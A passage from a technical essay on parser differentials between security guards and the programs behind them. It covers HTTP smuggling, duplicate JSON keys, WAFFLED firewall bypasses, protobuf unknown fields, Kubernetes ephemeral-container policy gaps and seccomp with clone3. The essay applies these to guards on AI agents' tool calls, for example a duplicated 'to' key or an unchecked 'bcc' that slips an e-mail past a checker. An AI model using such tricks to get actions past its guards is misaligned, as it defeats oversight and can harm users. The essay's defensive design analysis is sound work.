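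Kettle recommends using HTTP/2 between the front end and the back end. HTTP/2 is a binary protocol that builds each message's length into its format, which leaves very little ambiguity about where each message ends. Browsers can keep using HTTP/1.1 to reach the front end, because different users rarely share those connections.

Jeffries (2025), a developer of the Squid proxy, disagreed in *What about http 1 must die?*, calling the paper a list of theoretical flaws that might occur if somebody designs a program badly. Jeffries also noted that obeying the standard prevents a number of them. The second point is fair, but "theoretical" is hard to reconcile with the Cloudflare flaw or with the more than $350,000 that companies paid in rewards for the research.

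Compliance also depends on at least two programs, often from different companies, so a website cannot achieve it alone. Kettle reported a discrepancy between Amazon's load balancer and Microsoft's web server that Amazon already knew about. Amazon had chosen to keep the default because it did not want to break old clients that send malformed requests. Customers who know they need stricter settings can switch them on.

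Some software has since moved toward Kettle's position. NGINX added HTTP/2 connections to back ends in version 1.29.4 and tightened its reading of chunked bodies, which it described as a shift "from optimizing for compatibility to optimizing for security". But in March 2026 NGINX began to reuse HTTP/1.1 connections to back ends by default, which saves time on every request but creates the shared connection that smuggling needs. PortSwigger advises sites that cannot yet use HTTP/2 to consider turning reuse off. HTTP/2 is not immune either. Linuxiac's *Nginx 1.31 Released with HTTP Forward Proxy Support* lists a fix for a flaw that let attackers inject requests through HTTP/2.

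### Repeated names in JSON

An attacker can also make programs disagree about a tool call by repeating a name within a JSON object. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard known as RFC 8259, says only that names "should" be unique, and leaves the behaviour of software that receives repeated names unpredictable.

Suppose an e-mail call contains `to` twice, first with the value `accounts` and then with an outsider's address. A guard that keeps the first value reads this as a message to a colleague and approves it. If the e-mail tool keeps the last value, the message goes to the outsider. The guard has a rule for `to` and the schema declares the field, so there is no unrecognised field to refuse. Closing the schema does not help, because a validator normally receives the object after parsing, when the parser may already have discarded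 one of the values.

In the blog post *JSON Lesson* (2013), Bray observes that programs handle repeated names in a JSON object differently, and guesses that keeping the last value is the most common behaviour. ECMAScript, the standard behind JavaScript, requires it. In *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013), Crockford proposed that a parser should reject an object with repeated names, and that if it does not, it must keep only the last value. Crockford wanted an outright ban but thought it was too late for one. The proposed rule would have made all parsers that accept repeated names keep the same value, but RFC 8259 did not adopt it.

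ECMA-404, a parallel JSON standard, does not require unique names. A report to the RFC Editor in October 2025 that this contradicts RFC 8259 was rejected a day later. *duplicate names in json* points out that ECMA-404 leaves such questions to parsers and to the specifications for particular uses of JSON. A protocol for tool calls could therefore ban repeated names itself. It would still have to handle values that appear in two places in a message, as when MCP requests copy parts of the body into HTTP headers.

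### Measuring the disagreement

A web application firewall is a guard that searches web requests for signs of an attack, such as database commands typed into a form, before they reach the application. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) tested how often five well-known firewalls and six web frameworks, the libraries that applications use to read requests, interpret the same message differently.

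Their program generated requests containing a known attack, then left the attack unchanged while altering the rest of the request, such as the headers and the punctuation around the fields. The team sent each request through a firewall with default settings to a tiny application built on one of the frameworks. A case counted as a bypass if the firewall let the request through and the framework extracted the attack from it. Out of 373,670 requests, the team confirmed 1,207 bypasses across four of the five firewalls.

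The small proportion means little, because the requests were random variations and an attacker needs only one that works. However, the bypasses fall into 24 types, so there are far fewer than 1,207 separate faults. The attack text was never disguised, and these firewalls have rules to detect it. They missed it because they interpreted the message differently from the application.

### Rejecting, rebuilding or sharing a parser

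The simplest defence is to reject anything ambiguous, as nginx does when a request has two length fields. A guard on tool calls could likewise refuse any object that repeats a field name. This should block few legitimate calls, since there is no good reason for a call to include `to` twice.

When web servers reject ambiguous requests, old clients can stop working. Apigee's *Overview of Nginx 1.26 changes* told customers of that gateway service that requests with both length fields would no longer get through, and Amazon did not tighten its default because it feared similar breakage. Rejection also covers only the ambiguities that the guard's makers know about. If they do not realise that some framework parses an odd piece of punctuation differently, the guard will treat the message as unambiguous.

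Rebuilding the message deals with more of these unknown cases. A guard that only inspects a message parses the bytes, checks the result and then forwards the original bytes, which the recipient may parse differently. A guard that rebuilds discards the original bytes and writes a new message from the parsed form it checked. If its parser kept `accounts` and dropped the outsider's address, the new message contains only one `to` field, with the value `accounts`, so the e-mail tool never receives the outsider's address.

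RFC 9112's instruction to remove `Content-Length` before forwarding is a small case of this. Akhavani and colleagues built a tool that does it more fully for multipart forms, the format that websites use for file uploads. The tool uses a strict grammar taken from the standards to parse each form into a data structure that has no place for obsolete or optional parts, then writes a new form from that structure. They tested it on 63 of the requests that had bypassed firewalls. Strict parsing rejected 55 outright. The tool rebuilt the other eight, and Cloudflare's firewall then caught all of them.

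Rebuilding adds a step for every message and requires a careful parser and writer for each format. The team presents its tool, which handles only one format, as a proof of concept. Rebuilding can also break a signature or checksum that the sender computed over the original bytes. It can hide evidence too, because a guard that quietly reduces two `to` fields to one removes the clearest sign of an attack. It is therefore better to reject messages with repeated field names and rebuild the rest.

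The recipient must also be able to read the new message correctly. Many front ends accept HTTP/2 from browsers and rewrite each request as HTTP/1.1 for the back end. This is a kind of rebuilding, but Kettle considers it more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because it converts a message with one clear length into a format that has several ways to state the length. JSON has smaller problems of this kind. Even if the guard writes a very large number correctly, two programs that store numbers with different precision can read it as different values.

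A guard that rebuilds the action still needs a rule for fields it does not recognise. If its parsed form is a general JSON object, an unknown `bcc` stays in the rebuilt action and reaches the tool. If the form holds only fields the guard knows, rebuilding removes the rest, including `dry_run`, so a guard that is meant to refuse unknown fields must refuse them before rebuilding.

The third defence is for the guard and the recipient to use the same parser. Then they interpret even malformed input the same way, and the guard can forward the original bytes with any signature intact. But both must run the same version with the same settings, which means updating them together. A firewall in front of many customers' applications cannot match all of their frameworks. Sharing a parser also doesn't make it correct, so if a bug makes it drop a spending cap, both programs will drop it.

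Parsing only once avoids having to keep two copies consistent. An application that runs its own tools can parse the model's call, let the guard check the resulting object, and pass that same object to the function that carries out the action. This adds almost no overhead, but it does not work for a tool that runs as a remote service. The call has to be turned back into bytes to cross the network, and the service will read those bytes with its own parser.

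## Protocol Buffers and Kubernetes: keeping, dropping or refusing new fields

A guard and a recipient that share a parser can still understand a message differently if one of them is older and has no definition for a newer field. Google designed Protocol Buffers, a format for sending and storing structured data, for systems whose parts run different versions. Its developers have changed their minds about what an old program should do with a new field. Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of machines called clusters, is an example of how the same version mismatch affects guards.

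### Numbered fields

A developer who uses Protocol Buffers first writes a definition that gives every field a type, a name and a number:

```proto
message Payment {
  string payee = 1;
  int64 amount = 2;
}
```

The messages contain field numbers and values but no names. If the next version adds `bool dry_run = 3`, an old program will receive a field 3 that it has no definition for. A few bits beside the number give the kind of encoding, so the program can find where the value ends and keep reading. A new program that receives an old message without field 3 uses a default value, which is false for a `bool`. Protocol Buffers' *Language Guide (proto 3)* therefore lists adding a field as a safe change.

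"Safe" here means only that every program can still read the message, not that an old one will act on `dry_run`.

Developers must never reuse a field number. If they delete field 3 and give its number to another field, nothing in the format reveals that the sender and the reader used different definitions. The guide lists corrupted data and leaked personal information among the consequences, and calls a parsing error the best case. For a guard, a reused number is worse than an unknown one, because the guard will apply the old field's rule to the new field's value without detecting the change. Developers can prevent this by marking deleted numbers as reserved, which makes the compiler report an error if anybody tries to reuse them.

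### The reversal in version 3

In the second version of the Protocol Buffers language, a program that read a message and wrote it out again kept the fields it did not know. Xiao (2014) announced a third version, proto3, in *Protobuf Buffers v3.0.0-alpha-1* and listed "Removal of unknown fields" among its main features. Xiao gave no separate reason for the removal, but the general aim of proto3 was to simplify the language before Google built its new API platform on it, and to make it practical in more programming languages.

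In April 2015 Jonathan Briggs, a user in the same thread, described a problem with dropping unknown fields. A new server sends an older client a message with some new fields. The client drops those fields when it reads the message, changes one or two of the fields it knows, and sends the whole message back. The update then erases the new fields. Another participant recommended a field mask, a list of the fields to change, so that the server can leave the rest alone. Ong (2016), in *Forced serialization/deserialization of unknown fields in proto3 messages*, called the loss of unknown fields "a pretty severe restriction" and asked for a way around it.

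Version 3.0.0 came out in July 2016. The following April, the changelog in Protocol Buffers (2017) announced that unknown fields would return, and in August version 3.4.0 let some languages preserve them. Version 3.5.0, released on 13 November 2017, made preservation the default in most languages. Fuchsia's *RFC-0137* (2021), a design document for one of Google's operating systems, attributes the reversal to the cycle of reading, modifying and writing back that had caused problems for Briggs, and to intermediary servers, which pass messages between programs that may be newer than the servers.

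Tsai (2018), in *Upcoming Go protobuf release*, warned Go programmers that the reversal could cause trouble if they had relied on proto3 to drop unknown fields, for example to avoid leaking sensitive information. They would now have to call a function to discard the fields explicitly. Tsai added that their programs had depended on behaviour that the specification left undefined.

### Why a relay and a guard need different defaults

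If a relay that only forwards payments between two programs drops field 3, `dry_run`, a rehearsal becomes a real payment. If it keeps the field, the two programs can start using `dry_run` as soon as both support it, without waiting for the relay's operator. This avoids the delay that Thomson and Pauly found in phone networks, where new features had to wait for the intermediaries.

A guard in the relay's place will also forward both `dry_run` and `bcc` by default. Forwarding `dry_run` is good, but the guard should not forward `bcc` without having read it. A developer might write a guard that parses each message, checks the addressee and writes the message out again, without realising that the library keeps fields the guard does not understand.

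The language guide warns that unknown fields are lost when a program converts a message to JSON or copies it field by field. Some guards will need JSON because their rules are written for it. If such a guard checks the JSON, which lacks `bcc`, and then forwards the original bytes, the e-mail tool receives a `bcc` field that the guard never checked.

Fuchsia's developers made the opposite choice for their message format, FIDL, and had its libraries discard unknown data. They argued that preserving it makes it easy to pass arbitrary bytes, and handles that give access to system resources, "through unsuspecting components". They also argued that discarding it lets auditors rely on the schema as an accurate record of what can cross each boundary. They did not expect to reverse the decision as Protocol Buffers had, because Fuchsia encourages programs to communicate directly and to send partial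 updates.

For a guard, though, Fuchsia's design has an awkward feature. It says that libraries should offer no way to tell whether a message arrived with unknown fields, so a guard built on them can strip such fields but cannot refuse the message. The document considers two alternatives:

- A function could report that the library had discarded something. A storage service might use it to fail rather than lose data.
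- A schema's author could mark a field `@important`, which would set a bit beside that field in every message. A program that did not know the field would then have to reject the message.

The second, which Fuchsia left for a separate proposal, is close to the critical flag in X.509, except that the schema's author decides which fields carry it.

Google's *API Best Practices* for Protocol Buffers also makes an exception to preservation, saying that public APIs should generally drop unknown fields on the server to prevent attacks through them. Its example is a server that accepts garbage in unknown fields and breaks later, when a new release starts to use them. Storage makes this more likely because unknown fields survive when a program saves a message in binary form and loads it again, as kmcd.dev's *Protobuf Unknown Fields* explains. Similarly, a scheduled e-mail could sit in a queue with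 a `bcc` field that the tool ignores today but acts on after its next update.

### What Kubernetes does with undeclared fields

Kubernetes users write structured objects that describe what they want to run. The most common is the Pod, a group of containers (packaged programs) that run together on one machine. Users send these objects to an API server, which stores them for other parts of the system to carry out. Before it stores a change, the server calls a series of guards known as admission controllers. Some are built in, and others are webhooks, which are separate programs that the server contacts over the network. Mutating webhooks run first and may alter the object. Validating webhooks then accept or reject the result.

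The server also has its own treatment for fields that its schema does not declare. For years it dropped them and said nothing. A user who misspelled `readOnlyRootFilesystem`, a setting that stops a container from changing its own files, could end up with a container that was free to change them. This is the `dry_run` problem again, with a typing error as the cause. Kubernetes (2023) describes three modes that a request can now choose from:

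| Mode | What happens to a request with an undeclared field |
|---|---|
| Ignore | The server drops the field and carries out the rest, without comment |
| Warn (the default) | The server does the same but returns a warning |
| Strict | The server refuses the request |

Kubernetes' documented checks also cover repeated fields, which JSON parsers handle inconsistently. According to *KEP-2885* (2021), the proposal for the feature, the modes were experimental in version 1.23 (December 2021), reached beta in 1.25 (August 2022) and became stable in 1.27 (April 2023). The standard command-line tool, `kubectl`, uses strict checking by default. Someone using it therefore gets an error where an automated program that keeps the server's default gets a warning, which may well go to a log that nobody reads.

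Organisations can add their own kinds of object, called custom resources, to Kubernetes. Since version 1.16 (September 2019), the stable form of a custom resource definition has required a schema. Before storing an object, the server removes, or "prunes", any field the schema does not declare. The schema's author can keep undeclared fields in all or part of an object by setting `x-kubernetes-preserve-unknown-fields` to `true`. JSON Schema, by contrast, allows undeclared fields unless the author forbids them with `additionalProperties`.

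Unless a schema author has opted out, an attacker gains nothing by inventing a field, because the server removes it or refuses the request before any other component can act on it. Undeclared fields are therefore less dangerous for a guard in Kubernetes than for a guard on tool calls, where the tool may accept them. The problems for a Kubernetes guard come from fields that the schema does declare.

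### Ephemeral containers

Many administrators keep tools such as a shell out of their containers so that intruders cannot use them, but engineers then lack those tools when something breaks. Ephemeral containers let an engineer attach a temporary container, with any tools they like, to a Pod that is already running. Kubernetes' *KEP-277* (2019) lists them as experimental in version 1.16 (September 2019), beta in 1.23 (December 2021) and stable in 1.25 (August 2022). They were on by default from 1.23.

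Until then, a Pod could list containers for its main programs in `containers` and preparatory ones that run first in `initContainers`. The new feature added a third field, `ephemeralContainers`.

A common policy forbids privileged containers, which have extensive access to the machine they run on. Gatekeeper, a widely used policy webhook, has a rule for this in its library, and EKS Workshop, a set of tutorials for Amazon's Kubernetes service, reproduces an older version. That version checks every container in `containers` and `initContainers` and reports a violation if any of them is privileged. It does not check `ephemeralContainers`, so Gatekeeper allows a change that puts a privileged container there. Gatekeeper's setting to fail open or closed does not apply, because the guard has not crashed or timed out.

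Laine (2022), an engineer at the company Xenit, reviewed the main policy tools after the upgrade and found the gap in several of them. Gatekeeper needed no new code, but its library rules had to change. Kyverno, a competing tool, needed both a newer version and new rules. Pod Security Policies, the old built-in mechanism, was due for removal and no longer received new features, so it let an ephemeral container have any privileges. Laine advised anyone without another policy tool to delay upgrading to Kubernetes 1.23. Rules that companies had written themselves had the same gap, and no library update would fix those.

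The gap was also easy to miss in testing. The usual debugging command had no option for making an ephemeral container privileged, so an administrator testing the feature by hand would have seen nothing alarming. Laine confirmed the problem with a short program that called the API directly. The damage was limited because ephemeral containers cannot mount the host machine's files or join its namespaces, the divisions that keep containers apart from the host. Laine accepted this but pointed out that there are ways to get from a privileged container to wider access.

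### How the policy library and the official guidance responded

Laine, posting as phillebaba, also reported the gap to the library's maintainers in *PSP Ephemeral Containers*. They agreed to fix the rules but had no good way to tell users. The library had no numbered releases, so people who had copied a rule would not learn that it was out of date. The maintainers discussed a formal security advisory, and one argued that the fault lay in some policies, not in Gatekeeper. They decided to pin the issue to the top of the project's page and announce it on Slack, and to do the same in future cases.

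Then another contributor, mac-chaffee, noticed that the new rules were "necessary but NOT sufficient". Users add ephemeral containers through a separate API address, the subresource `pods/ephemeralcontainers`. Gatekeeper's subscription used a wildcard that covered resources but not subresources, so the server would not send it these requests, and the corrected rule would never have run when somebody attached a container. phillebaba had tested the rules only with a tool that applies them to sample objects, which bypasses the subscription.

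Gatekeeper began checking subresources in version 3.9.0. Its default settings, which Chainguard reproduces, now list them by name, including `pods/ephemeralcontainers` and the more recent `pods/resize`. Somebody has to extend that list whenever Kubernetes adds a subresource, so the list can fall behind as the rules did.

Kubernetes' own proposal, KEP-277, had already listed three ways for administrators to restrict the feature, as Laine quotes it: limit who may use the new address, write or install an admission controller that checks the contents, or switch the feature off. All three work, but only if the administrator has heard of ephemeral containers, and Laine considered this the biggest issue. Kyverno's *Block Ephemeral Containers* is a simple version of the second option that requires the field to be absent. As published, though, the rule is in audit mode, which reports violations but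 lets them through.

Even the Kubernetes developers overlooked one of their own guards when they added a new field. ImagePolicyWebhook is a built-in admission plugin that uses an outside service to check whether a container image is allowed. In July 2023, about nineteen months after ephemeral containers were enabled by default, CIRCL's *CVE-2023-2727* (2023) disclosed that users might be able to run forbidden images in ephemeral containers. Only clusters using both the plugin and ephemeral containers were affected, and the entry records no known exploitation. Because the same developers had written both the field and the guard, it is hard to blame the other oversights on careless administrators.

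Security teams still monitor the use of ephemeral containers. Elastic's detection rule *Kubernetes Ephemeral Container Added to Pod* (2026) raises an alert when anyone other than the system itself successfully adds one.

### Which fields a guard receives

Kubernetes often serves the same kind of object in several API versions, such as `v1beta1` and `v1`, and users may send any of them. A webhook's registration lists the versions it handles, and the `matchPolicy` setting controls what happens to the others. Under `Exact`, the server calls the webhook only for the listed versions, so a user can avoid the check by sending the same object in another version. Under `Equivalent`, the server also calls the webhook for the other versions, after converting the object to a listed one. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends `Equivalent`, which is now the default. Cai gave the same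 advice at a 2019 conference, in *Admission Webhooks Configuration and Debugging Best Practices*.

The conversion ensures that the webhook receives every request, but the webhook may still miss a field. If a field exists only in `v1` and the webhook is registered for `v1beta1`, the conversion may drop the field or store it in an annotation (a free-form note attached to the object) that the webhook's rules are unlikely to check. Operators can fix this by registering the webhook for the newest version and updating its rules to match.

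The list of fields can also change within the version a guard registers for. Kubernetes added ephemeral containers to the Pod within `v1`, and it warns webhook authors that even stable APIs are likely to change. A guard written for `v1` Pods in 2019 could receive a `v1` Pod with a third list of containers two years later.

A guard may lose a new field while reading the object. Many webhooks load each object into a data structure compiled from the API definitions available when the webhook was built. If that structure has no place for `ephemeralContainers`, the webhook will usually discard the field, and none of its rules can then check it.

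### Why guards should send patches

A mutating webhook can cause the same loss when it sends back its changes to an object. Kubernetes webhooks respond with a patch, a list of individual edits, which under Kubernetes guidance should include only the fields that need to change. For example, a webhook that ensures a web server has at least three copies should edit only `spec.replicas`. The guidance also recommends adding an entry to a list rather than replacing the whole list.

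The experience with Protocol Buffers helps explain this advice. Like the client Briggs described, an old webhook that sent back its own copy of the object would erase every field it had dropped. It can also erase those fields with a patch if it calculates the patch by comparing the original object with its own copy, because every field missing from the copy then looks like a deliberate deletion.

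The guidance uses `restartPolicy` as its example of a field added later. Setting it to `Always` on an init container turns that container into a sidecar, which keeps running beside the main program instead of finishing before the program starts. If an old webhook accidentally deletes `restartPolicy` while adding a label to the Pod, a sidecar that collects logs becomes an ordinary init container again. Since it never finishes, the main program never starts.

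Like a relay, a mutating webhook that makes a narrow patch passes on the fields it does not recognize, including dangerous ones. Kubernetes can accept this because validating webhooks run afterwards on the finished object. Its guidance suggests letting mutating webhooks fail open, provided that a validating controller checks the final state. A guard that edits some fields of a tool call and judges others could likewise make its edits first and then decide whether to refuse the call.

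Kubernetes also has a dry-run option. A webhook that does something outside the request, such as creating a record in another system, must not do it during a dry run. The webhook's author declares in its registration that it has no side effects on dry runs, and the server refuses any dry run that would call a webhook with side effects but no such declaration. A sender can therefore rely on `dryRun`, whereas the payment tool might ignore the field.

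### A current schema and outdated rules

Strict validation would not have caught a privileged ephemeral container, because the server's schema declared `ephemeralContainers` once the feature was on. Strict mode checks whether a field is in the API server's schema, not whether the guard can handle it. It was introduced as an experimental feature in the same release that turned ephemeral containers on by default. An administrator who enabled it that day and kept the old policies would have caught more misspelled fields, but the privilege checks would have been weaker than before because they didn't cover ephemeral containers.

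The upgrade itself caused the loss of protection, since the guard was unchanged and returned the same decisions for the same Pods as before. Better schemas do not prevent this, because they describe what the server accepts. Kubernetes' *KEP-5073* (2024), stable since version 1.36, has developers declare the validation rules for built-in objects more systematically, but the rules still serve that purpose.

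Broader rules help somewhat. A rule that searched for `privileged` at any depth in the object would have caught privileged ephemeral containers, because they use the same setting as other containers. It would not help with `restartPolicy`, which changes how long a container runs without using any word an older rule might look for. A policy that ignored init containers because they finish early would have become wrong once `restartPolicy` let them keep running, even though the field it ignored had not changed.

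A more reliable method is for the guard's operator to keep a list of the fields that somebody has considered and compare it with the server's schema before each upgrade. Kubernetes publishes its schema in machine-readable form, so a program can list the new fields. Somebody then has to write a rule for each one or record that it needs none. For example, a rule about storage limits in the Open Policy Agent library skips ephemeral containers because, according to a comment, they cannot set the field it checks. A later reader can tell that the omission was deliberate and check whether the reason still holds.

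The operator could go further and have the guard refuse any field that is not on the list. This would be laborious for Pods, which have many fields and gain more with new releases, and users would blame the guard for every feature that did not work after an upgrade. That is probably why policy libraries name what they forbid and allow the rest. Refusing unlisted fields is much easier for an e-mail tool with three or four arguments, because its operator can review the whole schema in a few minutes and a refusal after an update affects one tool instead of a whole cluster.

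## Linux system calls: accepting unknown fields only when they are empty

A guard that refuses every unlisted field also blocks requests in which the field does nothing, such as a payment call with `dry_run` set to false. For certain requests, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) avoids some of these refusals by ignoring an unknown field if it is empty. It refuses the request if the field contains anything.

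Linux programs reach files, the network and other programs through system calls, which are numbered requests to the kernel with a few arguments each. People update programs and kernels separately, so a new program often runs on an old kernel. Many systems also have a guard called seccomp, a kernel filter that decides which system calls a program may make. Docker applies a seccomp filter by default to the programs it runs in containers.

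### The rule for longer structures

The older call for opening a file, `openat`, ignores any flags (on-off options) it does not support. If a new flag restricts how the file may be opened, an old kernel will open the file without the restriction, which is the `dry_run` problem again. The successor to `openat`, `openat2`, was added in Linux 5.6 and returns an error for unknown flags, according to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*.

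`openat2` takes its options in a structure, a block of memory with fields in a fixed order:

```c
struct open_how {
    __u64 flags;
    __u64 mode;
    __u64 resolve;
};
```

Each field takes up eight bytes, so the structure is 24 bytes long. Developers may add new fields only at the end, so a longer structure is always newer. The program passes the structure's length along with it, and the kernel treats the length as a version number.

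Suppose a later version adds a fourth field, `no_network`, which stops the call from opening files on network drives. The structure is now 32 bytes long, and programs and kernels can meet in four combinations:

| Program's structure | Kernel's structure | What the kernel does |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bytes | 24 bytes | Copies the structure as it is |
| 24 bytes | 32 bytes | Copies 24 bytes and fills the other eight with zeros |
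| 32 bytes, the last eight all zero | 24 bytes | Copies the first 24 bytes and ignores the rest |
| 32 bytes, the last eight not all zero | 24 bytes | Refuses the call with the error `E2BIG` |

The kernel also refuses a structure shorter than the first published version, with a different error.

Several system calls already had rules like this, but their checks differed slightly and some were incomplete. One call rejected any structure that was not the exact size it expected. Sarai (2019), in *[RESEND,v3,1/4] lib*, put the rule into a shared function, `copy_struct_from_user`. Both `openat2` and `clone3`, a newer call for starting processes and threads, use it.

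The rule is safe only if a zero in a new field means "behave as before". `no_network` meets this condition, but a field called `allow_network`, with zero meaning no, would not. A new kernel would set that field to zero when it received an old program's 24-byte structure, and the program could no longer open network files. If a new program set the field to zero to forbid network files, an old kernel would ignore the zero and open them anyway.

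If developers keep to the condition, the kernel does not have to determine whether an unknown field widens or narrows the action. A program that sets `no_network` to 1 on an old kernel gets an error instead of an unrestricted file. In X.509 terms, every nonempty field is automatically critical, so nobody can forget to flag it.

The rule requires programmers to fill the whole structure with zeros before using it. Otherwise, a program recompiled against a newer definition may have leftover data in fields its author didn't know about, and an old kernel will refuse its calls. The rule covers only requests. Sarai found no equivalent for data that the kernel returns, because whether an old program can safely miss a new field there depends on the call.

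### Why seccomp cannot read the structure

A seccomp filter receives the number of the system call and the values of its arguments. The flags are one of those values in an `openat` call, but an `openat2` call instead passes a pointer, which is the memory address of a structure containing the flags. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that filters "may not dereference pointers", so the filter cannot read what is stored at that address.

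This limit prevents a race. The structure is in the program's own memory, so one part of the program could change it after the filter checked it but before the kernel used it. The kernel would then act on different flags from the harmless ones the filter approved. The effect is like that of a parser differential, although the filter and the kernel would both be parsing correctly.

The filter therefore has to allow or block such a call without inspecting its contents. Docker's default filter checks the flags of the older `clone` call to stop containers from creating their own namespaces. `clone3` moved those flags into a structure, so the filter cannot check them.

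One filter in systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, was meant to check file-opening calls. In *seccomp*, Poettering (2020) made it block `openat2` entirely, reasoning that programs generally needed a fallback for older kernels anyway. By contrast, ChromiumOS's *seccomp* records a decision to allow `clone3` in every policy that already had a rule for `clone`. Any such policy that restricted the flags of `clone` would leave the same flags unchecked in `clone3`.

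*Seccomp and deep argument inspection* (Edge, 2020) describes a solution that Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, proposed in 2020. The kernel would copy the structure once, let the filter examine the copy, and then carry out the call from that same copy. Similarly, an application that parses a tool call once and passes the checked object to the tool avoids differences between the call it checked and the call that runs.

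But a filter might also be older than the structure it examines. Jann Horn, another developer, pointed out that the filter could reject any structure longer than the one it was written for. Horn thought it would be slightly nicer if the filter could test whether everything beyond the known fields was zero. Programs compiled against newer definitions would then still pass an old filter if they left the new fields empty. This would have applied the kernel's rule to a guard, but it needed a new operation in the filter language, and the maintainer replied that the language was frozen.

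The problem was still open in September 2024, when Sarai (2024) presented another proposal in *seccomp filtering for struct pointers*. In *clone3() + seccomp = bad*, geofft and alip (2025) considered handing the call to a separate supervising program. alip noted that this is safe only if the supervisor can fully emulate the call, because if it merely approves the call, the structure can still change afterwards.

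Tool calls can contain pointers too. An e-mail tool might accept `body_file`, the path of a file to send as the message. A guard that checks only the call sees a harmless path. Even if the guard opens the file, another program may change the contents before the tool reads them. The guard could read the file once and put the text into the call, if the tool accepts text. Otherwise it must judge the call by the path alone, just as seccomp must judge `clone3` without reading the data its pointer refers to.

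### How clone3 broke containers

Most Linux programs make system calls through a C library, usually glibc. When glibc's developers adopt a new call, they often keep the old one as a fallback for older kernels. If the kernel returns the error `ENOSYS`, meaning "not implemented", glibc tries the old call. But Docker's filter returned `EPERM`, "not permitted", for every call missing from its list of allowed calls, including calls newer than the list.

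This first caused serious trouble with `faccessat2`, which checks whether a program may access a file. `EPERM` ("not permitted") can be a genuine result of that check. Weimer (2020), in *[RFC] Linux*, therefore considered it wrong for glibc to fall back whenever it received `EPERM`, and sketched a series of test calls to find the source of the error, but nobody adopted them.

The developers of runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, discussed the problem on GitHub in *seccomp filter should return ENOSYS for unknown syscalls*. One participant suggested listing only the calls to block, even if that let new calls through. Others wanted to keep failing closed and argued that only the error was wrong, since a filter that returns `ENOSYS` "effectively just emulates an old kernel". Another participant said the problem was that the filter returned the same error for calls its author had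 rejected and calls its author could not have known about.

The filter's profile (its configuration file) did not record which missing calls its author had rejected and which the author had never considered. Sarai made runc guess from the call numbers, as described in *seccomp* on GitHub (cyphar, 2021). Linux numbers new calls roughly in order, so runc would return `ENOSYS` for any call numbered above the highest one in the profile. Missing calls with lower numbers would still get `EPERM`, on the assumption that the profile's author had considered them and deliberately left them out.

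When a reviewer asked about a profile that listed call 440 but not call 439, cyphar confirmed that call 439 would get `EPERM` and that this was intentional. The change was merged on 31 January 2021.

Docker's profile had a gap of this kind. According to an analysis on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, the profile had listed `faccessat2` (number 439) since version 20.10, but not `clone3` (number 435). On 26 February, Docker released version 20.10.4 with a longer list by Sarai, which added `close_range` (number 436) but still left out `clone3`. Under runc's rule, listing either `faccessat2` or `close_range`, both harmless calls with higher numbers, could make `clone3` fail with `EPERM`.

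Few people noticed until July, when test versions of glibc 2.34 began to use `clone3` by default. glibc treated any error except `ENOSYS` as final, so programs in affected containers could not start threads. Pagure's *[azure] clone3 and glibc 2.34 in container* records one such failure on Microsoft's Azure.

The failures were hard to diagnose. In *RFC*, on glibc's mailing list, Weimer suspected `close_range`, while the analysis on Launchpad pointed to `faccessat2`. The line also depended on the version of libseccomp, a library that translates call names into numbers. If an old version did not recognise a name, runc did not count that call, so the same profile could produce different errors on different machines.

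Weimer asked whether glibc should drop `clone3` from the release. Instead, *seccomp* (Berrangé, 2021) changed Docker's profile to list `clone3` explicitly. Containers with broad administrative powers may use it, and all others get `ENOSYS`. glibc then falls back to `clone`, whose flags the filter can check. Docker shipped the fix on 25 October 2021, three months after Berrangé wrote it. The release notes describe it as support for `clone3`, although most containers still could not use the call. The restriction was still in place in August 2024, when Horn (2024) warned other developers about it on a Linaro mailing list.

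In the meantime, some users got past the wrong error for one call by switching the filter off, which also removed its protection against all other calls. Weimer got a failing test to run by adding one line that disabled seccomp for the container, and several projects linked from GitHub's *[20.10 backport] seccomp* mention similar workarounds.

### Refusals that let the caller recover

For ordinary containers, Berrangé's fix changed only the error that the filter returned for `clone3`. The filter still blocked the call, but `ENOSYS` made glibc fall back to code already written for old kernels. The build tool Lix returns the same error for every call its filter does not list. The reason given in a code comment is that such calls "did in fact not exist not too long ago".

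`ENOSYS` is not the right error for every blocked call. Sarai objected to returning it for `clone` itself, because existing profiles rely on `EPERM` when they block particular uses of that call. A program is also unlikely to have a fallback for a call that every kernel supports.

Falling back can also make a program less secure. `clone` was a good fallback because it does the same job in a form that the filter can check. But programs often use `openat2` for a restriction that `openat` lacks. For example, its `resolve` field can keep an untrusted file path from leading outside a chosen directory. A program that falls back to `openat` loses that protection unless its author has implemented it another way. Weimer (2020), in *[PATCH] syscalls*, complained that container filters forced programs to emulate new security calls insecurely.

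A guard on tool calls should likewise return different errors for a field its policy forbids and a field it has no rule for. An agent that retries after a validation error could then give up on the forbidden field, but look for another way to achieve what the unrecognised field was for. The guard shouldn't suggest leaving out the unrecognised field, because removing a field such as `dry_run` could turn a trial run into a real action.

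When a guard rejects an action, it can also report what it supports. According to a 2019 message on the kernel's mailing list (LKML), the kernel does this for `sched_setattr`, a call that controls how programs share the processor. When it refuses an oversized structure, it writes back the size it supports. `openat2` does not do this, so a program has to find the limit by trying different sizes. A proposal on the Linaro mailing list would let programs query which fields are supported before they use any. A guard could similarly publish its list of known fields, and a cautious agent could check that `dry_run` was on it before attempting a payment.

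### When an empty JSON value could count as absent

A guard following the kernel's rule would strip an unrecognised field if it were empty and refuse the call if it had any other value. The vLLM server could then have accepted requests with `strict` set to `false` and still refused those with `true`.

JSON tools, however, have no shared convention that an empty value means "behave as before". An e-mail tool might send messages by default and later add a `send` field, where `false` means saving a draft instead. If a guard treated `false` as empty and stripped the field, the tool would send the e-mail. Similarly, a spending cap of 0 could mean that the agent may spend nothing, so stripping it could let the agent spend freely. Passing such fields on unchecked is also risky, because `require_confirmation: false` might switch off a safeguard that the tool applies by default.

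The rule therefore needs the tool's publisher to promise, as kernel developers do to each other, that an empty value in any field added later will have the same effect as leaving the field out. `null` is probably the best empty value to use, because it can stand in a field of any type and has fewer everyday meanings than `false` or 0. It can still have a meaning of its own. In an update to a support ticket, `assignee: null` may remove the person responsible, while leaving the field out keeps them. The publisher would have to design new fields to keep the promise. For example, `send` would become `draft_only`, with `true` to save a draft and `null` to send as before.

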